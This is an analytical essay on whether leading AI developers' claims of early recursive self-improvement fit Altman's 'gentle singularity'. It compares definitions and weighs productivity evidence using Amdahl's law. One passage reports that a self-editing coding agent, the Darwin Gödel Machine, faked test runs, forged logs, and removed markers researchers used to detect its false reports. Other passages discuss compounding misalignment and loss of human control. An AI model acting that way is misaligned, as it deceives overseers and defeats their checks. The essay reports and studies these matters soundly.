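# Optimistic essays that admit early AI self-improvement: can an accelerating AI transition be gentle?

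## The two claims and the terms they use

In a few essays, heads of AI companies describe a transition to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that people can manage, while admitting that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The prime example is *The Gentle Singularity*, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted on his personal blog on 10 June 2025.

Two claims in Altman's essay are in tension. He writes that the tools his industry has already built will help it find new insights and make better AI systems, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that each generation of AI helps make a better one. Later he writes that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

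As Shivam recounts in *AI singularity explained*, the statistician I.J. Good in 1965 imagined a machine that could design a better version of itself, which would then design a still better one, in a loop too fast for humans to follow. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge later described the result as a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, because humans would no longer be the ones shaping it. That point is the "singularity" in Altman's title. Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word with a 2005 book, expected an unmistakable break. Altman keeps the word and a small version of Good's mechanism, but describes the singularity as "gentle".

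### The course of the essay

Altman opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He adds that the change has so far been less weird than one would expect. Robots do not walk the streets and people still die of disease, yet AI systems already outdo people in many ways. His rough timeline has agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that find novel insights probably in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the physical world perhaps in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and says that with those and "good governance" people could in theory have anything else.

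Altman then turns to acceleration, and reports hearing from scientists that AI has made them two or three times more productive. He cites no survey, and he is referring to scientists in general, not AI researchers. He considers it most important that people can use AI to do AI research faster. If they could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, he writes, the rate of progress would be "quite different". Those would be tenfold and 120-fold speed-ups, and Altman does not explain how research would reach them from a twofold or threefold gain. He also describes feedback loops outside the laboratory. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres to run it, and robots might one day run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots and chips. As data centres begin to build other data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity.

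He expects people to keep up, with wonders becoming routine and then the minimum people expect. He counts the disappearance of whole classes of jobs among the "very hard parts", but he expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before, and a new social contract to arrive gradually. He writes that progress is one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back.

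An exponential process doubles at equal intervals. Research that ran 120 times faster would shorten those intervals, unless the remaining problems grew harder at the same pace. The smooth curve and the decade of research in a month are therefore different forecasts, and Altman introduces the second only with an "if".

Altman discusses safety most fully near the end of the essay, where he tentatively proposes a path in two steps ("might be something like"). Developers should first solve alignment, by which he means a robust guarantee that AI systems learn and pursue what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which serves a user's short-term preferences by overriding the long-term ones. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He expects plenty of mistakes,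 some serious, and trusts society to learn from them quickly. The essay closes with the wish that humanity may scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

On a podcast in July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Shivam points out that this is a bolder claim than the larval self-improvement loop Altman described in 2025. But Altman still described the change as gradual. In the same interview, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he said that AI had advanced along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He also acknowledged that putting the technology in people's hands "may be a little messy".

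### How a frontier model is made

Understanding what a larval loop could be requires a rough idea of how people make a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). They start with ideas, such as a change to the model's internal design or a new source of training data. Engineers write code to try an idea, and researchers then run experiments, mostly on small models because a full-size run is too expensive for testing a guess. What works goes into the large training run, in which many thousands of chips adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Further training on good examples and graded attempts turns the result into a chatbot or an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps, for example by writing and running programs). Testers measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and report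 the faults they find to the people working on the earlier stages.

All of this uses compute, the processing power that developers need to train AI, run it and carry out experiments. A laboratory with too few chips has to queue its experiments, even if its programmers never tire.

AI can help at every stage, though unevenly. The fullest description is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how their company uses its own model, Claude. They divide the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Claude writes code and checks other people's changes for bugs before they enter the company's software. It also runs experiments. In a standard exercise at Anthropic, Claude speeds up a program that trains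 a small model by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing the code, while the goal and the correctness checks stay fixed. Claude can also repair training runs that break down. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines, and Claude found the one obscure setting at fault in about two hours.

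AI help is weakest with ideas. By Anthropic's account, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing which goals are worth pursuing. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and no outsider has the same access to its laboratory. Still, the distinction between doing the work and choosing it is useful for sorting developers' claims.

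### The research loop and its three forms

A research loop forms when a model helps to build its successor, and the successor is better at helping to build the next model. How much this loop matters depends on what work is left for people to do.

| Form of the loop | Who chooses the goals | Who does most of the work | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted research | People | People, with AI as a tool | People |
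| Delegated research | People | AI | People |
| Full RSI | AI | AI | AI |

Altman's "larval version" of self-improvement is assisted research. He says it differs from an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025), published within days, also took him to mean that researchers use AI to help them develop more capable AI.

Kahn paired it with a small experiment that goes a step further. A team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, together with the researcher Jeff Clune, built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits itself. The agent takes a programming test, reads the logs of its performance, then proposes and makes one change to its own code. The new version then takes the test. Versions that work go into an archive, even if they score worse than the version they came from, and the agent can start its next attempt from any of them,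 which keeps it from getting stuck. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common test of software repair, had risen from 20% to 50%. In this small example of delegated research, people chose the test and the rules of the archive, and the agent rewrote the program around a language model but did not build a new model.

The term RSI is used inconsistently. In June 2026, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added "We are not there yet". Scientific American, reporting on that text, wrote of successors built "with little human input", which is a looser definition. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry. He was using the term more broadly, for AI's growing ability to build the next generation, so his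 statement does not imply that Anthropic had met its own June definition. Here, "full RSI" means the strongest form, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human involvement, and any other use of RSI specifies the form meant.

Good's intelligence explosion is a research loop in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last, until AI far exceeds human ability. A research loop can instead run at a steady pace or slow down if each new gain is harder to find than the one before.

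Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The term doesn't imply a speed, and people in the field argue over slow and fast versions. The introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) gives "FOOM" as another name for fast takeoff. Kahn uses "takeoff" for the moment when self-improvement begins, which fits Altman's statement that takeoff has started. He places Altman in the slow, or "slowish", camp because of Altman's title.

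The remaining two terms, alignment and human control, are easily confused. Alignment means that an AI system's aims and conduct are what its developers and users intend. Human control is people's practical ability to understand, correct, restrict or stop AI systems and their development. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that people can keep control of a misaligned system. It sometimes reported running tests on its code when it had not, and forged logs to match. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it complied in many cases, but in others it removed the markers they used to detect the false reports. They still saw what it was doing, and had a complete record of its code changes that it could not alter. However, this was in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), with an agent simple enough for people to check.

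### Which texts are at issue

Of the developers' essays discussed here, only Altman's calls the transition gentle, so it would be unfair to attribute that claim to Amodei. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) sketches what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, democracy and work within five to ten years of its arrival "if everything goes right", and he is as hopeful about the benefits as Altman. He rejects a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, because experiments, hardware and human institutions take time. But he does not expect the transition to be comfortable. In a footnote, he puts the pace he describes close to the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". In another, he expects that AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

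His later essays combine the optimism with warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the period ahead "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which is nearly the opposite of gentle, but says he deeply believes humanity can prevail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he repeats his hopes for medicine and growth, then warns that unchecked RSI could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, again describes both great benefits and serious risks. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, he still holds in Part 2 that AI cannot yet build its own successor, though it may soon be able to. Both men lead companies that sell the technology they describe. Amodei conceded in 2024 that AI companies that dwell on the benefits can seem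 like propagandists.

Altman's two claims could fit together in three ways. They contradict each other if a larval loop must grow into one that outpaces everybody, because nobody could then call the result manageable. They may instead only seem opposed because the wording is loose. Assisted research is much weaker than full RSI, and "gentle" could mean that capability rises gradually, that people and institutions can bear the pace, or that they can still correct serious mistakes along the way. Or "manageable" may be a conditional promise, which holds only if developers first solve alignment and then spread access. Altman's two-step path lends some support to this last reading, but he forecasts how the change will feel before he introduces the two steps, and he hedges that forecast only with the word "probably".

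## What the developers concede

The earliest of these statements is a denial Altman made when Nate Silver interviewed him for the 2024 book *On the Edge*. According to a footnote in the book, Altman called the possibility of training an AI to make a better AI "really scary" and said that OpenAI was not pursuing it. Silver quotes only those two words and paraphrases the rest. The forum user who posted *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement* suspected a misunderstanding, because they had never seen OpenAI promise to keep AI out of AI research and had assumed that automating such research was part of its plan.

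A commenter on that post noted that people use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) both for a model that keeps improving itself without human intervention and for the ordinary sequence in which one generation helps researchers build the next. Altman may have been denying only the first. His 2015 blog posts offer some support for this, since he suggested a rule in them that self-improving software should need human intervention before each new iteration. If so, his denial fits most of what OpenAI has published since. As Silver worded it, though, the denial also covers weaker forms of RSI, which OpenAI plainly does pursue. It now has a team named Recursive Self-Improvement, and its advertisement for *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes the team's task as building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research at OpenAI.

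### 2025: a larva and some glimpses

In his 2015 posts, Altman thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", getting out of control very quickly, or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. By June 2025, he no longer sounded afraid. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he forecasts the gradual version and treats the vertical part as an illusion of looking ahead. He begins his disclaimer about autonomous AI with "Of course", as if the gap between assisted research and full RSI were too obvious to dwell on, and in the next paragraph moves on to robots that build robots.

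Seven weeks after Altman's essay, Mark Zuckerberg opened Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* by claiming that the company had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He does not say which systems he means, what they changed, or whether people chose and checked the changes, so his claim could mean anything from assisted research to full RSI. The essay is optimistic and soon turns to personal assistants and smart glasses, with a short passage on "novel safety concerns" later.

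Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reported that Meta's researchers had observed systems improving "without human input". Zuckerberg had not written that, and the addition turns his vague remark into a claim of something close to full RSI. Al-Sibai, at Futurism, was more careful, allowing that the remark could be a fib, a very generous description of something ordinary, or a sign that Meta was much further along than almost anyone realized. The second seems most likely, if only because Meta's programmers could have been using AI coding tools, as programmers elsewhere were, and that alone would fit what Zuckerberg wrote.

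In October 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run projects independently, by March 2028. The reported goal doesn't specify whether the second system would also choose its projects, which would take it beyond delegated research. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published that November, OpenAI judged that its systems were closer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher" than to 20%. Yet it described the field as still getting closer to recursive self-improvement, which it said might be a reason for the whole field to slow down. Five months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had written that a larval version of recursive self-improvement was already present. The two texts are compatible only because "larval" is so vague. In the November text,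 OpenAI also called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic while expecting day-to-day life to "feel surprisingly constant".

### Early 2026: the loop has "already started"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a far darker essay from January 2026, Amodei reports that AI writes much of the code at Anthropic, which substantially speeds up work on the next generation of models. "This loop has already started," he writes, and it may be only one or two years from the point where the current generation "autonomously builds the next".

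He describes assisted research turning into delegated research, reporting that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI, and he predicts full recursive self-improvement. He connects the two with the words "this loop", as though the weaker form would become the stronger one if it kept going, but in that passage he does not explain how AI would take over the choice of what to research. In 2024 he had expected AI to contribute less to building better AI than readers might imagine, so his view had changed a lot.

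Amodei qualifies the forecast, saying that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood" and that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. He says the essay assumes that his intuition is "at least somewhat correct". But he also writes that he can feel "the clock ticking down", so a reader could come away with either caution or urgency.

The following month OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and claimed that the model had helped to engineer itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes a milder passage from the announcement, which describes AI-assisted research. In it, OpenAI says that Codex speeds up research projects that had run for months or years across the company, and that many of its researchers find their jobs fundamentally different from two months before.

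### June 2026: two definitions in one month

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a proposal for US federal law, reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". It defines RSI as AI speeding up AI development, so a researcher who fixes a bug with a chatbot's help is already taking part in it. OpenAI treats RSI as a quantity for a government institute to track and says it could be "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade", but admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's central requirements depend on RSI metrics that do not yet exist. Without such metrics, it is hard to know how early the "early signs" are. The blogger behind thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed OpenAI's statement about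 early signs but thought the company was still not being candid with readers about the full scope of the problem.

OpenAI also softened its target for 2028 that month. Altman and Pachocki wrote in a company post that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, read this as a retreat from the previous autumn's goal of a fully autonomous researcher. It does look like one, since AI working in tandem with human researchers is at most delegated research.

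Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from the same month, is the most carefully worded of these texts. Favaro and Clark write that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. People still supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method", which is close to a definition of delegated research. They use "recursive self-improvement" only for full RSI, which they say has not arrived and is not inevitable. The tone is worried, but the text reads like an institute's report, with footnotes that qualify the company's own numbers. They then set out three possible futures.

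In the first, the trend stalls. Favaro and Clark list several possible reasons. The curves that look exponential may be S-curves, which flatten after a steep middle. More data and compute may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's models would still spread through the economy and change it a good deal, but governments and societies would have more time to adapt than in the other futures. Anthropic includes this future "for completeness" and considers it unlikely, because none of the abilities it can measure has yet stopped following the curve. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the early part of an S-curve doesn't flatten either.

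In the second future, AI does most of the development while people set the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence suggests this is where things are likely heading. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark worry that this productivity could serve purposes such as surveillance of entire populations or manipulation tailored to each individual. They also note that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met this limit, because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

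In the third future, full RSI, AI systems design and refine their own successors. Compute and new efficiencies would set the pace, and people would mostly oversee and check a "virtual lab" run by AI. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. Alternatively, the rare misconduct of today's models might compound as each model built the next, until people lost control. Favaro and Clark add that most people would still experience change at the speed of its slowest parts, because even the most intelligent AI would have to wait decades to see what a drug does over that time.

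They also answer the objection that humans still do the part of the work that matters most, choosing the problems. They reply that big ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, they argue, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration".

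The word "compounding" goes too far for that case. Suppose that choosing directions is 5% of the work and that AI does the other 95% instantly. By Amdahl's law, research then runs 20 times faster. That is an enormous gain, but it won't grow unless the human share shrinks or people get faster at their part. For the gain to keep growing, Anthropic needs a further assumption, such as its less cautious suggestion that research judgement is another skill AI lacks for now but will learn. Several outsiders doubted that AI was so close to that point. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article from that June, quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who expected progress to take longer than Anthropic did, and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of MechanizeWork, who pointed to shortages of data and compute.

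### September 2026: happening, starting to happen, not happening

In *Research acceleration* (2026), one of two texts it published on 6 September, OpenAI says that by its own measurements it has built the promised research intern. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so although single tasks can be delegated to the system, its role in the research programme as a whole is still closer to assistance. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and says that the usefulness of automated research is not a reason to pursue rapid RSI. Near the end of the text, however, it describes progress towards aligned RSI as important for its mission.

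The other text, Pachocki's personal essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), begins with a night in 2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. He now has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement (RSI), with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. This suggests a move from delegated research towards full RSI. He also says that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI", because he believes there is no other way to remain at the frontier. This is very different from what Silver reported in 2024. Pachocki immediately denies, however, that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for researchers collectively, and calls for "extreme caution".

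Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the argument circular, because Pachocki's best reason for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. Pachocki warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, and wants confidence in safety to limit the pace. But he does not explain how a company that believes it must pursue RSI to stay at the frontier would hold back if its rivals did not.

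Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) more narrowly than OpenAI had in June. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today", and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely. This agrees with Anthropic's June text. But of AI agents that can do several days of a researcher's work, he says, "This is not recursive self-improvement", only evidence of where AI is heading. In June, OpenAI had used that term for AI that speeds up AI development, in a blueprint that Lehane recommends in the same post. The evidence had not weakened in those fourteen weeks, since OpenAI was claiming more for its agents in September than in June. Business Today reported on 22 September that a further OpenAI post repeated the denial and warned that without enough safeguards people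 might lose practical control over how AI develops.

By contrast, Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same week as Lehane's post, that RSI is "starting to happen" across the industry, and that since about the summer it has been the main reason for drastically faster progress. He links to Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's June report as support. But Pachocki expects RSI in the future, and Favaro and Clark say in the report that it is not here yet. Their texts support Amodei's claim only under his own looser definition, which counts delegated research, and perhaps less than that, as RSI. He is openly alarmed, and says that the industry should pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all".

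| Date | Source | What self-improvement means there | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | Tools help people make better AI (assisted research) | Yes, in "larval" form |
| July 2025 | Meta | Not stated | Yes, in "glimpses" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI writes code for the next model, and later builds it alone | The first part, yes |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | AI speeds up AI development (assisted research is enough) | "Early signs" |
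| June 2026 | Anthropic | AI designs and develops its successor alone (full RSI) | No |
| September 2026 | Lehane | AI independently drives successive generations (full RSI) | No |
| September 2026 | Amodei | AI is increasingly able to build the next generation (delegated research) | Yes, it is "starting" |

The disagreement over whether RSI has begun is thus largely about what the term means. The developers differ much less over what their systems do. In 2025 Altman wrote about tools that help people. A year later OpenAI and Anthropic were describing agents that receive a goal, find a method and carry it out, while people choose the goals and step in when needed. Both companies place full RSI in the future, and neither treats it as certain.

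### Promotion or warning

Investors would like to hear that a company's product is beginning to build the next one, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In *RSI Is the New AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick finds "some marketing" in Anthropic's report, along with a lot of sincere belief, and the analyst Michael Spencer observes that the latest batch of huge early funding rounds went to start-ups built around this trend. The programmer Simon Willison thought the term RSI had become a slogan. In *Research acceleration* (2026), he called 6 September "RSI day at OpenAI" and suspected that RSI was "their new AGI". The blogger prinz, in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (2026), complains that others have mindlessly copied Altman's ideas, and gives Zuckerberg's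 glimpses as an example. prinz also reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models too, has said that we have entered the singularity, though that remark is not evidence of who does the research.

The usual reply is that sellers do not normally ask the government to restrict their products. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for yearly independent audits, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Days later, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could make it possible to slow frontier development, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, Lehane endorsed four California bills, some of which he said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. Amodei complains that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture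 (shaping the rules in one's own favour).

The reply is persuasive, but the kind of regulation matters. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a federal institute would test the most capable models before release but could not approve or block them. If the institute ran late, developers could release anyway. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. A large company could easily accept such oversight, and the Institute for Security and Technology noted that most early commentary had asked why OpenAI wrote the blueprint at all. Still, audits and incident reports would be a burden, and a company interested only in promotion could have left out any request for regulation, as Zuckerberg did in his letter.

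The charge of hype is weaker when a statement could hurt the person or company making it. It is strongest against Zuckerberg, who risked nothing because he offered no evidence or detail that anyone could check. It is weaker against Anthropic, which warns in its report that its most striking measure of coding output almost certainly overstates the real gain. It is weaker still against Pachocki, who writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company about to list its shares would be unlikely to choose that statement to promote itself.

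Lehane's denial is odd from this angle, because a promoter would want to keep the grander label. But OpenAI had already said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI before it is safe, which gave it good reason to describe its present work as something else.

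## How strong the research loop is now

The strength of a research loop depends on how much faster AI progress as a whole becomes. Developers have published far more about the share of the work that AI does and the speed-up of single tasks, which are easier to count but don't measure the overall speed-up. Even if Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, people may still do more than a fifth of the work, and research there need not run five times as fast.

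### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Suppose an engineer spends a third of the week writing code and the rest planning, reading results and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI wrote all the code instantly, its share of the coding would be 100%, but the engineer would finish the work only one and a half times as fast, because everything else would take as long as before.

Amdahl's law turns this into a formula. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose AI speeds up 80 hours of a 100-hour project tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI then did its part ten times faster again, the project would still take 20.8 hours. It would always take at least 20 unless AI also helped with the part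 that people still do.

Speeding up research speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that progress also depends on compute and data, which AI assistance does not directly supply. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, and extra experiments must share the same limited stock of chips. Linch infers that AI must speed up research work by far more than double to double overall progress, so a measured doubling of progress understates how much AI is helping. Sceptics can use the same reasoning to discount reports from researchers who feel several times more productive, since their laboratory may be advancing only a little faster.

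### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's figures are self-reported, but the company explains how it obtained most of them. The 80% is the share of lines merged into its production code in May 2026 that it could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers this conservative because its attribution has gaps and automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much sooner the next model will arrive.

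Output per engineer is closer to a measure of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, argued in a note based on the eightfold rise that the gain for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than twofold.

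Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of research.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa takes the rise in AI-written code as a sign that the technology is helpful, not as "a great leap". His reading of the code figures is fair, but Anthropic also has evidence about experiments and judgement.

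#### What the staff believe

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which avoids the problem with the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

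In METR's best-known trial, from 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown may not apply to today's agents. When METR collected new data for early 2026, many programmers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison hard.

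The trial's finding about self-assessment has held up better than its finding about speed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. A poll with the same weaknesses could not establish a fourfold gain either.

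#### Experiments and research decisions

The largest multiple in Anthropic's June report, 52, measures how much faster a small training program ran after Claude optimized it, not how fast Claude works. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a speed-up of real training. Comparing models is more informative, because they all received the same task. Within a year, Claude went from roughly human level to far beyond it at a job with a fixed goal and an automatic score. But if such tuning made up a tenth of research work and Claude did all of it instantly, research as a whole would go only about 11% faster.

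How well a model chooses the next step is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments when researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude on open-ended problems, in sessions from January to March 2026. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

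Anthropic selected those moments because the human choice had room for improvement, and it acknowledges that this was not a like-for-like comparison. As a check, it ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

This is far from general superiority. A model that wins 64% of the time when the researcher has gone astray and 20% when the researcher has chosen well would win more than half of all decisions only if researchers went astray in over two-thirds of them. The rise from 51% to 64% may still reflect a real improvement, but it amounts to about 17 of the 129 moments, and a Claude model was the judge.

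#### The share that Claude "leads"

In September, Anthropic began publishing its R&D Automation Index, a direct measure of how much of its research AI does. The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records and put 26% of its AI research and development in August at AL4. The share in February was below 1%.

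At AL4, a person writes the prompt and supervises the work, so this is delegated research, although Anthropic's word for it, "leads", suggests that AI has more authority. More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. None was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without a person.

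The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The share of work Claude leads rose from below 1% to 26% within six months, the steepest change in any of Anthropic's figures. However, Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The index also measures only the share of work, so people could hand over a quarter of their tasks and find that the remaining ones still limit overall progress.

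### What OpenAI's research intern does

OpenAI's evidence, also self-reported, is mostly about how much its researchers use agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. "Researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

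The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. OpenAI was counting hours of running time, so an agent that spent eight hours on a dead end would have completed a workday. Kahn, in Fortune, instead described the figure as more than three days of research output for every human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it more carefully, as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

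OpenAI also found that the average experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. This is closer to a measure of research speed, but OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over that period, and more chips would allow more experiments even without help from agents. Less formal evidence comes from the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another human-run support channel.

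OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on, to designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output, so the agents were contributing very little to the choice of research goals. People may be keeping that work for themselves, or the agents may not be good at it.

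People also have to step in often. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's research intern is meant to handle tasks of a few days, which are several times longer.

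An intervention can be as small as a one-line correction during six hours of work, and OpenAI does not report how long each one took. But a researcher who must stay available to make that correction cannot hand over the task and return when it is done. For many longer tasks, the arrangement is closer to assisted research than the word "intern" suggests.

Naam, the sceptic about an intelligence explosion, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rising success rates if both concern the same kind of task. But the difficulty of the tasks matters as much as the trend, because agents can become steadily more reliable at well-specified jobs without getting any better at open-ended research.

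Anthropic reports clearer progress on open-ended work. On problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Like OpenAI, though, Anthropic relied on AI to judge success. Its staff also gave Claude the problems, so the rate doesn't show whether Claude could have picked good ones itself.

OpenAI says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it does not estimate the overall speed-up from any of this. It says the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures. It expects the least automatable tasks and the supply of compute to matter more as agents take over the easier parts, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

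### Whether progress itself has sped up

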